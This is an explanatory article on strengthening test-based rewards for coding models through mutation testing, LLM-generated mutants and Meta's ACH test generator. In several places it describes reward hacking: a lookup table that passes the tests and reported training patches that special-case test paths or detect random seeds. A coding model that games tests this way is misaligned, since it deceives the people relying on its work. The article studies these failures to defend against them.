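# Using generated mutants and tests to strengthen rewards for coding models

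## Tests as rewards and mutants as a check on tests

Reinforcement learning from test results is one of the main ways developers train language models to write code. The model writes programs, a computer runs tests on them, and each program that passes earns a reward that makes the model more likely to write similar programs. This requires no human grading, but because the reward depends only on the tests, the model is also rewarded for incorrect programs that pass.

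Mutation testing is a technique from the 1970s for finding gaps in a set of tests. An engineer takes a correct program, puts a small fault into a copy of it, and runs the tests on the copy. If the faulty copy passes, the tests have a gap, and the engineer can write a new test to close it. Language models can now both invent the faults and write the tests, which makes the technique practical to try on the large collections of tasks that reinforcement learning needs.

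### How test results become a training signal

A training task has a description of the work and a set of tests for the result. The work may be a short exercise, such as writing one function, or a repair in a real code base. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the repair version. The model starts with a repository (all the files of a software project) and an issue (a written report of a bug or missing feature). It searches and edits the files and runs commands over dozens of steps, then finishes with a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. A script then runs the tests on the changed code. The reward is 1 if the patch passes and 0 if it does not, so an attempt that finds the right file and almost fixes the bug gets a reward of 0, the same as one that does nothing useful.

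The model in training, which researchers call the policy, makes several separate attempts at each task. *SPROUT*, a recent project on software repair, used eight per task in its standard training run, *SPROUT* (2026) reports, over 2,115 tasks. The usual update rule is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which scores each attempt against the other attempts at the same task:

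$$\text{score}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, $\bar{r}$ is the mean reward over all attempts at the task, and $s$ is the standard deviation of those rewards. Training then adjusts the policy to make attempts with positive scores more likely and attempts with negative scores less likely. If two of eight attempts pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing attempt scores +1.73 and each failing one −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every score is zero and the task provides no training signal in that round.

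SWE-bench Verified is a widely used public set of 500 repair tasks from GitHub issues in 12 open-source Python repositories, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. Its main purpose is to evaluate models. A patch passes if the tests that failed because of the bug now pass and the tests that passed before still do. Each task also includes the fix that the project's developers wrote, called the reference patch or, in many papers, the gold patch.

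### Two kinds of error, and why one of them pays

A false acceptance (often called a false positive) occurs when the tests pass a wrong program, and a false rejection (a false negative) occurs when they fail a correct one. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) found that the kind of error a checker tends to make depends on what it checks. Programs that compare mathematical answers with an answer key mostly err by rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected format. Unit tests, the small automatic checks that programmers write for their code, mostly err by accepting wrong programs, because a test suite tries only a few inputs.

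The reward is the only information about correctness that GRPO uses. In the earlier example, where two of eight attempts are right, suppose the tests also accept one of the six wrong programs. Its score rises from −0.58 to +1.29, the same as the two right programs, whose scores fall from +1.73. The effect is worse on hard tasks. If all eight attempts are wrong, correct tests would give each a score of zero. But if the tests accept one of them, it scores +2.65, and the policy can learn from the task only to write more programs like it.

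How much this matters depends on whether the error repeats. Suppose tests err at random, so that any wrong program has a 20% chance of being rewarded and any right program has a 10% chance of being denied a reward. Right programs then receive an average reward of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.2. The gap has shrunk from 1 to 0.7, which weakens the signal, but all wrong programs do equally well on average, and right programs still receive the highest average reward. Gupta and Joshi write this gap as $J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$, where $\rho^+$ is the false acceptance rate and $\rho^-$ is the false rejection rate. In theory, learning goes in the right direction whenever $J$ is above zero.

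Real test suites, by contrast, tend to repeat their errors. A suite is a fixed list of checks, so a wrong program that passes once will pass every time, apart from the odd test whose result varies from run to run. The policy can therefore earn full reward whenever it writes that program. It has to find the program first, so Gupta and Joshi call a false acceptance exploitable only when the policy produces the accepted behaviour often enough for training to reinforce it. Once that happens, each round of training makes the behaviour more common. An average error rate can hide this, because a suite that wrongly accepts one program in a thousand is nearly harmless if the policy never writes such programs, but quite harmful if it learns to write little else.

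In controlled arithmetic experiments, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, 2026) planted errors and found that random ones mostly delayed training, whereas repeatable false acceptances could stall or wreck it. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines the errors in a suite already in use. These are also persistent and specific to each task, but nobody chose them for being easy to learn, and they may not do the same damage.

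### Mutants, kills and survivors

The practical problem is to find the wrong programs that a test suite accepts before the policy does. Mutation testing tries to do this by making wrong programs on purpose. Jia and Harman's *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing* traces the idea to a student paper Richard Lipton wrote in 1971.

A small example is enough to introduce the vocabulary. A library charges 2 for each day that a book is late, up to a limit of 30, and nothing for a book that comes back on time or early. Here is a correct function with three tests. (Three is a realistic number: MBPP, a popular collection of short Python problems, has three tests per problem on average, by the count of Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*.)

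```python
def late_fee(days):
    if days <= 0:
        return 0
    return min(2 * days, 30)

assert late_fee(0) == 0
assert late_fee(3) == 6
assert late_fee(20) == 30
```

A mutant is a copy of a correct program with a deliberate fault. Traditional tools make mutants by applying rules, such as swapping one operator for another or changing a number. Mothra, an early system for Fortran, had 22 such rules. A test kills a mutant if the correct program passes the test and the mutant fails it. A mutant survives if it passes every test in the suite. The table shows what happens to four mutants of the library function.

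| Change | Effect | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| `2 * days` becomes `2 + days` | A book three days late costs 5 | The second test kills it |
| `min` becomes `max` | A book three days late costs 30 | The second test kills it |
| `days <= 0` becomes `days == 0` | A book two days early costs −4 | It survives |
| `days <= 0` becomes `days < 0` | None | No test can kill it |

The `==` mutant would have the library paying people to return books early, and none of the three tests notices, because none of them tries a negative number. One more line kills it:

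```python
assert late_fee(-2) == 0
```

The `<` mutant, by contrast, always behaves like the original. With zero days, it skips the first `return`, reaches the last line and computes `min(0, 30)`, which is also 0. It is an equivalent mutant, so no valid test can kill it. Equivalent mutants are a persistent problem in mutation testing because an engineer can spend a long time looking for a test that does not exist, and no algorithm can decide in every case whether two programs behave alike. Kiele and colleagues cite estimates that 5–20% of mutants are equivalent.

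A test suite's mutation score is the share of non-equivalent mutants it kills. The three original tests score two out of three, and adding the fourth raises the score to three out of three. The score depends on which mutants someone thought to make. Each new test also needs a correct expected answer, which here comes from the library's rule. For a bug in a large project, the right answer can be much harder to establish.

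Programmers more often judge their tests by line coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during testing, but this is a weaker measure. The three original tests have 100% coverage of both `late_fee` and the faulty `==` version. To reveal a fault, a test must run the faulty line with an input on which the fault changes the result, and then compare the result with the right answer. Saarland University's *Mutation Testing* lecture gives the extreme example of a test that runs all the code and then asserts that true is true. This test has full coverage, but its assertion can never fail, so it would score zero against mutants unless one of them crashed.

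### The two assumptions behind the method

The standard defence of using one-symbol edits in place of real mistakes, even though they look like a poor substitute, rests on two assumptions. Jia and Harman credit both to *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978). The competent programmer hypothesis is that programmers write code that is correct or nearly so, so a few small edits would fix any faults. The coupling effect is the claim that tests sensitive enough to catch all the small faults in a program will tend to catch the larger ones too.

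Two years later the same three authors and Timothy Budd gave the argument a precise form. Let $P$ be the program under test, $f$ the function it ought to compute, and $\Phi$ the set of programs close to $P$. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980), in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, require a set of test inputs $D$ with two properties:

1. $P(x) = f(x)$ for every $x$ in $D$.
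2. Every $Q$ in $\Phi$ either behaves exactly like $P$ or gives a different result from $P$ on some $x$ in $D$.

Suppose $P$ is wrong. The competent programmer hypothesis implies that some nearby program $Q$ is correct. $Q$ does not behave like $P$, so by the second property there is a test input on which they differ. $Q$ gives the correct answer on that input, so $P$ gives a wrong one, which contradicts the first property. Hence $P$ is correct. The coupling effect makes the procedure practical because it allows the tester to check a small set of single-edit mutants instead of all of $\Phi$.

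The evidence for coupling is good but limited in range. Jia and Harman report that in Jeff Offutt's experiments on small programs, tests that killed all the single-edit mutants also killed over 99% of mutants with two or three edits. But those larger faults were still combinations of small ones, and nobody had selected them for getting past the tests. Budd and colleagues proved a version of coupling for decision tables (simple programs that match conditions to actions) in which no two rules have the same set of actions. They also found a pair of tables outside that class for which it fails.

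Both assumptions concern programs that people write. Budd and colleagues were explicit about the limit: passing the tests shows that a program is correct or else "pathological", by which they meant that it did not come from a competent programmer with a good understanding of the task. When tests serve as a reward, the same reasoning runs from the other end. The correct program is already at hand, in the form of the reference patch, and the mutants stand in for the wrong programs that a policy might submit. If the tests kill every non-equivalent program close to the reference, then a submission that passes is either right or a long way from the reference. A human programmer tends to stay close to a correct solution because solving the task is the aim. Reinforcement learning pushes a policy toward whatever passes, and a program can pass without being close to any solution:

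```python
def late_fee(days):
    return {0: 0, 3: 6, 20: 30}.get(days, 0)
```

This function looks up the three tested answers in a table and returns 0 for everything else. It contains neither the daily rate nor the limit from the library's rule. It passes all three original tests, and it also passes the fourth, which killed the surviving mutant, because −2 is not in the table and 0 happens to be the right answer. A program that is wrong on almost every late book therefore still earns the full reward from a suite that kills every killable mutant in the list above.

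More mutants would help up to a point. Changing `days <= 0` to `days <= 1` produces a mutant that survives all four tests. The test that kills it, `late_fee(1) == 2`, also catches the lookup table, but the table's author could then add one more entry. For any finite list of tests, there is a table that passes them all, so the practical defence is to make such a table hard to find. One way is to hide the tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that the model does not see the tests on that benchmark.

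Programs of this kind appear in real training data. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined patches from the training data for SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model. The data's creators had kept each patch because it passed its tests. One wrong patch added a special case for the exact path the test checked. Another detected the random seeds the test used and returned answers from a table. The data also contained more ordinary mistakes, which a mutant could easily resemble. For example, one patch loaded only 400 of the 589 components it should have.

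## How language models generate mutants

Methods for generating mutants differ mainly in how much information the generator uses. A traditional tool uses only the syntax of the code. A language model can also use the code's purpose, and if its prompt includes the existing tests, it can look for a fault that those tests would miss. Most work with language models has left the tests out of the prompt, an approach Kiele and colleagues call test-blind generation.

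### Rules, masked tokens and placeholders

mutmut, a mutation tool for Python, applies a fixed list of edits wherever they fit. It adds 1 to whole numbers, for example, and changes `<` to `<=` and `break` to `continue`. The library function `late_fee` contains four whole numbers, so the add-1 rule gives four mutants. Three of them fail the tests immediately. The fourth is the surviving `days <= 1` mutant, but the tool has no way to tell in advance which of the four will matter. PIT, a similar tool for Java, edits compiled bytecode instead of source text. Its rules, as PIT's *Basic Concepts* describes them, include changing `>=` to `>`, removing method calls and altering return values.

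An early use of language models was to make the edits look more like something a programmer would write. *μBERT* (Degiovanni and Papadakis, 2022) hid one token (a name, number or operator) of a Java program at a time. CodeBERT, a small model trained on about 6.4 million programs, then predicted the five most likely tokens for the gap. When the `%` was hidden in a leap-year function containing `year % 4`, two of the five predictions were `%` again, two were `/` and one was `-`, which left two distinct mutants. Hiding the 4 gave four more, including 100 and 400, which appear elsewhere in the function. Tests selected to kill μBERT's mutants exposed 27 of 40 real Java faults. Tests selected to kill PIT's mutants exposed 26, although PIT had made more than four times as many mutants.

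With larger models, researchers could request bugs in plain language. *LLMorpheus* (Tip, Bell and Schäfer, 2024) replaces fragments of JavaScript, such as the condition of an `if` or the arguments of a function call, with the word PLACEHOLDER. It then prompts the model with the surrounding code and the original fragment to write three buggy replacements and explain each one. This produces mistakes that would take a very long list of rules to generate by rule. In a time-zone library, for instance, one mutant called `Math.round` where the original called `Math.abs`.

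Across 13 packages, 47% of the 6,712 mutants survived the packages' own tests. This rate depends heavily on the tests. One package, q, accounts for 1,792 of the 3,155 survivors, and without it the rate is 29%. Tip and colleagues examined 517 survivors by hand. They judged 78% to be real changes in behaviour and 20% to be equivalent, compared with about 1% equivalent for a rule-based tool on the same packages. They told the model that its job was to find weaknesses in the test suite, but did not show it the suite.

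Later test-blind systems give the model other information. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents SMART, which searches 130,000 real bug fixes for ones that resemble the code at hand and puts them in the prompt as examples. In one case, the model copied the pattern of a real bug that mixed up rows and columns, and changed a call to `getRowCount` into a call to `getColumnCount`.

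### Showing the model the tests

Kiele and colleagues included the tests in the prompt and told the model to write a mutant that passes them. They used two similar collections of problems, MBPP (378 problems) and HumanEval (164). Each problem comes with a description, a correct solution and a few base tests, on average 7.7 per problem in HumanEval. EvalPlus, an extension of both collections, has about 80 times as many tests for HumanEval and 35 times as many for MBPP. The researchers kept these extra tests from the models and used them to check the mutants. Five models each wrote one mutant per problem, in a single attempt and without running any code.

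The main prompt sets out three steps: find a gap in the base tests, plan a small change that exploits it, and check by reasoning that the changed program would still pass every base test. The fault must appear on valid inputs. The instructions also forbid rewriting the whole function or using arbitrary "magic numbers", which would rule out the lookup table that wrongly passed the tests for `late_fee`.

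That function can illustrate what the tests add. Its four tests try 0, 3, 20 and −2 days, and nothing between 3 and 20. A model that knows this could replace the last line with a flat charge after the first week:

```python
return 2 * days if days <= 7 else 30
```

A book ten days late would then cost 30 instead of 20, and all four tests would still pass. A model that hadn't seen the tests might produce the same fault only by chance.

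For comparison, Kiele and colleagues ran a test-blind version of the prompt, which kept the same instructions but left out the tests, so the model was told to pass tests it could not see. The table sorts the HumanEval mutants from mutmut and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model that did best when shown the tests, into the study's four outcome classes.

| Outcome | Meaning | Gemini, tests shown | Gemini, tests hidden | mutmut |
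|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid | Does not run, or times out | 7 | 0 | 1,063 |
| Rejected | Fails a base test | 4 | 143 | 1,473 |
| Success | Passes the base tests, fails a hidden test | 144 | 20 | 126 |
| Undetected | Passes both sets of tests | 9 | 1 | 179 |
| Total | | 164 | 164 | 2,841 |

A mutant in the Success class is a verified fault, meaning that it is wrong but the base tests accept it. When Gemini 3.1 Pro was shown the tests, its rate of verified faults was 87.8% on HumanEval (87.7% in the paper's abstract) and 79.1% on MBPP. Without them, the rates were 12.2% and 23.0%. The model still produced faults easily without seeing the tests, but the base tests caught most of them.

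mutmut's rates were 4.4% and 5.7%, but these are shares of a much larger number of mutants, because the tool makes every edit its rules allow. In absolute terms it produced 126 verified faults on HumanEval, not far behind Gemini's 144, though some problems may account for several of them. On MBPP the gap was wider, at 195 to 299.

All five models did better when they could see the tests, but the gains varied widely. On HumanEval, GPT 5.1 Codex Mini rose from 11.6% to 81.1%, Qwen3-32B from 17.1% to 41.5%, and GPT 4.1 Mini from 5.5% to 31.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked only third when the tests were hidden. Its advantage with visible tests seems to come from predicting, without running code, whether a mutant will pass them. When it could see the tests, only 4 of its HumanEval mutants failed a base test, compared with 45 of GPT 4.1 Mini's. A more structured prompt, which required GPT 4.1 Mini to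 list two or three blind spots and trace every test, lowered its rate to 16.5%.

The verified faults were not especially subtle. Kiele and colleagues measured subtlety by the share of hidden tests that a mutant fails. When models were shown the tests, the median for most of them was between roughly 10% and 30%. This was about the same as without the tests, and the data showed no clear difference from mutmut. If a mutant fails 20% of the hidden tests, ten of them picked at random would catch it about 89% of the time. Many of these faults therefore survived because the base suites are very small, and the results may not carry over to a suite with hundreds of good tests. The study did not vary the strength of the base tests to check this.

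GPT 5.1 Codex Mini took about 30 seconds per HumanEval mutant, while mutmut took 2.4. But the model was faster per verified fault, at 37 seconds compared with 54 for mutmut, because so much of mutmut's output was useless. This comparison leaves out the fees for using the model. Including the tests made prompts longer but reduced the number of tokens used per verified fault for every language model except GPT 4.1 Mini.

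### What the instruction to evade adds

In an earlier experiment, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) also put tests into the prompt and found no benefit. For *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing*, they asked models for mutants of Java methods and varied the context in the prompt. Their main measure was the share of real bugs for which at least one mutant failed some of the same tests as the bug. Adding a method's unit tests lowered this share from 85.0% to 83.9% for GPT-4o and from 85.5% to 84.7% for DeepSeek-V3, but they did not consider these differences statistically significant.

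One reason is that the measure depends on the failing tests a mutant shares with a real bug, so a mutant that passes every test adds nothing to the score. If the tests had helped the models write mutants that are harder to detect, the score would have fallen, if anything.

The same experiment also recorded how many mutants the tests killed, which is a more direct check. When the tests were added to the prompt, the share that survived went from 23% to 20% for GPT-4o and from 24% to 25% for DeepSeek-V3, so the models evidently did not use the tests to avoid detection. Kiele and colleagues suggest this is because the models were asked only for mutants, not for mutants that would get past the tests. Tests are also a good guide to what a function is supposed to do, so a model that sees them and is told only to add a bug may well break the behaviour they check.

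This explanation is plausible but untested, because Kiele and colleagues did not try showing the model the tests without telling it to evade them. They did try telling it to evade the tests without showing them to it, and this achieved little. The two studies suggest that the model needs both the tests and the instruction, although they used different languages, models and measures.

A model can also learn about the tests by trial and error. In another experiment, Kiele and colleagues allowed up to two retries per problem. If a mutant failed a base test, the model received the input, the mutant's output and the correct output. With this feedback, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate on HumanEval rose from 12.2% to 83.5% when the prompt did not include the tests, with an average of 2.27 attempts per problem. When the prompt included the tests, the rate rose to 98.2%, with an average of 1.19 attempts.

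The 83.5% is no longer strictly a test-blind result, since every failure revealed a base test. The hidden tests also helped both figures, because the model was told to try a different approach when a mutant also passed those tests. A developer working on a real suite would not have that signal. *Test vs Mutant* (Chang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses feedback that is available in practice. Its mutant writer receives the lines that the tests never run and the earlier mutants that survived.

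### Mutants that pass every available test

A mutant that passes both test suites, including the hidden tests, may be equivalent to the original or may contain a fault that no test catches. With the tests shown, Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 65 such mutants, 9 on HumanEval and 56 on MBPP. One of the researchers checked them by hand and judged that 49 were real faults, 9 were equivalent and 7 depended on something the problem description left open. One of the 7 came from a task that asks for three dictionaries to be merged but does not specify which value to keep when two of them share a key.

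If the 49 mutants count as faults, Gemini's success rates rise to 92% on HumanEval and 90% on MBPP. But one person assigned the labels, and some are debatable. For example, one of the 49 is a mutant of a function that counts how often a substring occurs in a string, and its fault appears only when the substring is empty. Someone else might say that the problem description does not specify the answer in that case.

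Equivalent mutants are a problem when building rewards because new tests are written to kill surviving mutants, and any test that appears to kill an equivalent mutant must be checking something other than correct behaviour. Equivalent mutants are also more common among survivors than among all mutants, because they always survive. If a fraction $e$ of all mutants is equivalent and a fraction $s$ survives, then equivalent mutants make up $e/s$ of the survivors. With the standard prompt used by Wang, Chen and colleagues, which did not include the tests, 3 of 96 sampled GPT-4o mutants were equivalent and about 26% of all its mutants survived. These figures predict that 12% of survivors would be equivalent, close to the 11 of 95 they found in a separate sample of survivors.

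Showing the model the tests reduces this problem, because many more of the surviving mutants are then real faults. In Kiele and colleagues' study, 508 Gemini mutants passed the base tests, and only 9 of them (just under 2%), all found by hand, were equivalent.

### Samples and attacks

Test-blind mutants are a sample of the faults that the generator tends to write, so the share that survives is an estimate of how often the suite accepts wrong programs of that kind. A policy in training may write different kinds. Many of the survivors point to gaps that are easy to find by other means. Among the non-equivalent survivors that Wang, Chen and colleagues sampled from GPT-4o, 63% were in code that the tests never ran, which an ordinary coverage report would have shown.

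Gemini's 87.8% means that a capable model that can read HumanEval's base tests, and is trying to get a wrong program past them, usually succeeds on its first attempt. Because these mutants are written to evade the tests, the figure does not estimate the share of all wrong programs that the tests accept.

Keeping only the mutants that pass the existing tests turns a sample of mutants into an attack on those tests, even if the generator was not told to evade anything. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that works this way. Its prompt includes the existing tests but asks only for a certain type of bug, and the system then keeps the bugs that the tests miss. *SWE-ABS* (2026), a project on software-repair tasks, explicitly asks for faulty versions of the reference patch that pass the original tests.

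When mutants are chosen because they survived the original test suite, that suite's mutation score on them is zero by construction, and any new test that kills one raises the score. The increase shows that the new tests close the gaps they were written for. To find out whether they also catch other wrong programs, a developer has to run the tests on programs that weren't used to write them.

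## Meta's system for writing tests from surviving mutants

Automated Compliance Hardening (ACH) is Meta's system for generating bugs that its existing tests miss and writing new tests to catch them. Foster and colleagues ran it from October to December 2024 on Android code from seven of the company's platforms, including WhatsApp, Instagram and its wearable devices. They aimed to protect privacy by adding tests that should fail if an engineer later changed the code and exposed personal data.

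### From a written concern to a new test

The process starts with text about something that could go wrong, such as a legal requirement, an engineer's worry or the record of an old bug. Meta (2025) said when it announced the tool that this text could be incomplete or even contradict itself. In the trial, the concerns came from privacy bugs that Meta had already found during development.

The code was in Kotlin, a language for Android apps, which groups related functions (called methods) into classes. ACH handled one class at a time, and a single language model, Llama 3.1 70B, did all the writing and judging:

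1. The model receives the concern, an example of an earlier bug, the class and its existing tests. Its instructions are to rewrite each method with a typical bug that would violate privacy in a similar way, and to mark the changes with comments.
2. ACH builds the mutant and runs the existing tests on it. If the mutant doesn't build, or a test kills it, ACH discards it. The search stops at the first mutant that survives.
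3. ACH removes the mutant if its text is identical to the original. Otherwise, the model compares the two versions and answers whether they always behave the same. If it thinks they differ, it must explain how.
4. The model receives both versions again, with the original labelled as correct, and writes extra tests that should pass on the original and fail on the mutant.
5. ACH runs the new tests on both versions and keeps those that behave as intended.

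Suppose the library once paid a member by mistake. Given that concern about the `late_fee` function, the model could generate the surviving `days == 0` mutant and then write a test that kills it.

The final step lets Meta guarantee that every test ACH proposes builds, passes reliably on the current code, and catches a fault that no existing test catches. These guarantees come from running the code, so they hold even if the model has misinterpreted the class. However, the guarantee about faults covers only the mutant itself.

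Foster and colleagues also hoped that the tests would be relevant to the concern and match the style of the surrounding tests. Running the code can't establish either, so they left both judgments to the engineers who reviewed the tests. Relevance was especially uncertain because ACH went through classes without first checking whether they related to privacy.

### Most surviving mutants got no test

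The trial covered 10,795 classes. The table shows how many mutants were left after each step.

| Stage | Number | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Mutants written | 31,677 | |
| Mutants that built and passed the existing tests | 9,095 | 29% |
| Mutants that the model judged non-equivalent | 4,660 | 51% |
| New tests that killed a mutant | 571 | 12% |

The equivalence check removed almost half of the 9,095 surviving mutants. Of those removed, 2,246 were exact copies of the original, the model classified another 1,016 as equivalent, and it gave no clear answer on 1,173. The filter before this check helps explain why there were so many copies. An unchanged program always passes its own tests, and ACH stopped searching a class as soon as something passed, so a copy could end the search before ACH found a useful mutant.

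The 571 tests amount to 12% of the mutants that the model judged non-equivalent. Some of those judgements were wrong, and after checking a sample by hand, Foster and colleagues estimated the number of non-equivalent mutants at 3,897, which raises the rate to 15%. So about 85% of the faults that the old tests missed still had no test.

Some of these faults may have been impossible to catch, because a mutant counted as non-equivalent in the hand check if it changed the program's internal state, even if the change never affected an output that a test could check. In other cases the model presumably failed to write a working test. The rate varied between platforms, from 4% for wearables to 30% for WhatsApp. Foster and colleagues regard their results as a baseline, since they used simple prompts and one model without extra training. A stronger model would probably catch more of the faults.

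### Comparison with a coverage tool

Of the 571 tests, 277 (49%) added no line coverage. They caught new faults in lines that the existing tests already ran, for example by using different inputs. A tool that kept only tests that add line coverage would have discarded them.

ACH writes tests with a modified version of TestGen-LLM, a tool Meta already had. *Automated Unit Test Improvement using Large Language Models at Meta* (Alshahwan, Chheda and colleagues, 2024) describes the original. A model proposes extra tests for a class, and the tool keeps those that build, pass five times in a row and run at least one line that the existing tests don't. In late 2023 it improved 196 of the 1,979 test classes Meta tried it on, and engineers accepted 73% of its suggestions. One test they rejected ran a method that no other test had reached, but it contained no assertion, only a note to add one.

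Foster and colleagues compared the two tools on ACH's mutants. TestGen-LLM produced tests for 32% of the classes and ACH for only 5.3%, but ACH killed 15% of the likely non-equivalent mutants and TestGen-LLM only 2.4%. The comparison favours ACH, because its model was given the mutants it had to kill. TestGen-LLM also had no tests in the classes that contained 70% of the mutants it missed. Without those classes, its kill rate is roughly 8%, which is still well below ACH's overall rate even though it covers only classes where TestGen-LLM produced tests.

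### What the engineers thought

In December 2024, engineers working on WhatsApp and Messenger reviewed 191 of ACH's tests and accepted 140 (73%). They also rated 175 tests for relevance to privacy on a five-point scale. They judged 63 (36%) possibly or definitely relevant and gave 64 the lowest score.

The engineers therefore accepted many tests that had little to do with the original concern. Their comments suggest they liked tests that covered nontrivial new code or a tricky edge case. They tended to reject tests of trivial code and tests written in an unsuitable style, such as those using an outdated interface.

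Messenger engineers accepted 90% of their tests and WhatsApp engineers accepted 55%, although the WhatsApp engineers rated theirs at least as relevant. Foster and colleagues suspect a difference in team culture. The researchers had also removed some tests from the first Messenger batch because they expected engineers to find them irrelevant, but acceptance was still 86% in a second, unfiltered batch. The 73% acceptance rate is good evidence that engineers found the tests worth keeping, but weaker evidence that the tests will catch bugs people are likely to make, since reviewers could approve a test for other reasons.

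### Why the equivalence check did so well

Foster and colleagues examined 381 mutants by hand to measure how well the model recognised equivalent mutants. They report precision, the share of mutants judged equivalent that really were equivalent, and recall, the share of all equivalent mutants that the check found. The table shows how both changed as the researchers added simple text comparisons. An "unsure" answer from the model counts there as a judgement of equivalence.

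| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Model, plus removal of identical copies | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Model, plus removal of copies that are identical once added comments are stripped | 0.95 | 0.96 |

Comments made such a difference because, in 93 of the 381 cases, the model that wrote the mutants had added a comment describing a bug without changing the code. One such comment described skipping a check on whether a user was inactive, but no check had changed. These comments often led the judge to call the mutant non-equivalent. With the comments removed, an ordinary text comparison could show that the mutant and the original were the same.

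The counts behind the last row are inconsistent. Stripping comments should not change the number of truly equivalent mutants, but it falls from 233 to 191. Counting all 64 equivalent mutants that the check no longer missed as correct detections would give a precision of about 0.93 and a recall of 0.97, so the overall result barely changes.

Foster and colleagues attribute these figures to the kind of mutants the model had to judge, not to any skill at judging whether programs are equivalent. Most of the mutants either plainly changed the program's behaviour or plainly left it unchanged, and the human checker had to stop and think about only 10 of the 381. Mutants from a model that writes subtler faults would be harder to judge.

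Other research gives reason for caution about prompted judges. In *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection*, Shu, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models on 3,302 pairs of Java programs and 1,088 pairs of C programs, each with an original and a mutant. The best results came from models they had trained further on labelled examples. Models that received only a prompt, like the one in ACH, did worse.

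Foster and colleagues care more about the judge's precision than its recall, because if the judge wrongly calls a real fault equivalent, Meta loses any test that the fault might have led to. If the judge misses an equivalent mutant, ACH wastes computing time trying to write a test for it. Neither mistake puts an equivalent mutant in front of an engineer, because ACH proposes a test only after it has passed on the original code and failed on the mutant.

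### When the current code is wrong

ACH relies on the current code to define correct behaviour. If a class already leaks data, a test that records what the class does will accept the leak as correct. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta, 2025) calls this limitation the Regression Only Trap. Tests that must pass on the current code can catch regressions, which are changes that break something that used to work, but not bugs that are already there.

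In their example, every new product in a database should start with an empty list of suppliers. A test checks this with the Python expression `not locs`, which is true for an empty list but also for `None`, Python's marker for a missing value. If the current code wrongly returns `None`, the test will pass for as long as the bug remains.

A test can also require buggy behavior. Suppose the library's own `late_fee` function had contained the `days == 0` mistake from the start. A model working from that code might write a test asserting `late_fee(-2) == -4`, which would pass now and fail once somebody fixed the function.

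Meta's main protection against such tests is human review. Harman and colleagues argue that an engineer may need only seconds to see whether an assertion is reasonable, and that the review is worth this small delay. ACH also gives the engineer an example of a fault the test catches, so the engineer still has to judge only whether the test is right to pass on the current code.

### Testing a change before it goes in

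In September 2025, Meta said it was working to extend ACH to other subjects and programming languages. It also invited other researchers to work on the harder problem of writing tests that find bugs in a proposed code change before it joins the main code. Harman and colleagues call these catching tests, and call the kind ACH produces hardening tests. Hardening tests pass when they are written and are meant to detect bugs introduced later, whereas a catching test fails straight away, so someone has to decide whether the change or the test is wrong.

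In *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried two ways of using mutants to generate catching tests. The simpler one treats the proposed change as a mutant of the old code and has a model write a test that passes on the old code and fails on the new. Most changes are harmless, so many of these tests fail because of a change in behavior that the engineer intended.

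In their other method, a model reads the proposed change with its title and summary, infers what the engineer wanted to achieve, and lists ways the attempt could go wrong. It then puts each fault into a copy of the old code and writes a test to catch it. The system then runs these tests on the proposed change. If one fails, the engineer may have made a mistake similar to one on the list.

This method produced at least one failing test for 7.9% of the changes for which it generated tests, compared with 4.0% for the simpler method. When Becker and colleagues ran ACH on the old code, without any information about the change, the figure was 1.6%. Knowing what an engineer is trying to do evidently helps a model guess which tests will fail on the changed code, but it doesn't settle whether those failures indicate real faults.

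Finding out whether a failure pointed to a real bug took much more work. Becker and colleagues used fixed rules and a group of language models to screen out probable false alarms, which reduced human review by about 70%. Between mid-September and the end of October 2025, they contacted 41 engineers about suspicious changes in behaviour. Eight were real bugs, four of which would have caused serious failures. The other 33 alerts did not lead to a confirmed bug, even though people had helped choose which alerts to send.

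This success rate of about one in five was acceptable because engineers could dismiss a false alarm within a few minutes. Each alarm was a short message asking whether a certain change in behaviour was intentional. The tests also need no upkeep. Meta (2026) explains that they never join the company's permanent test collection, and that people review them only when they catch a bug.

### From protecting code to grading it

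A training pipeline can use ACH's method almost unchanged, with the reference patch in place of the current code. But ACH's tests are meant to catch bugs introduced later into a program that is assumed to be correct, whereas tests used for a reward have to check previously unseen programs.

ACH's tests will mostly run on later versions of the same class, written by engineers who want the software to work. Becker and colleagues estimate that a hardening test fails on only about 1% of the changes to which it is applied. A policy, by contrast, may solve a task in a completely different way from the reference patch. A test that depends on an incidental detail of that patch can then reject a correct solution, though the same test might cause no trouble for years in ACH.

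Training also rewards the policy for passing tests, so the policy may learn to write the fault in a surviving mutant that has no test. An engineer at Meta might never make that fault. Leaving 85% of the known faults without a test is therefore a more serious shortcoming in a reward than in a system that adds tests to protect existing code.

Finally, Meta's engineers rejected 27% of the ACH tests they reviewed, and they could say whether a suspicious change was intentional, whereas during training there is no author to ask. A single pass through the tasks in *SPROUT*'s standard run would produce 16,920 programs, and the tests would have to grade all of them without human help. Any human review has to happen before training starts, when nobody yet knows which programs the policy will write.

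## Strengthening the tests of software-repair tasks

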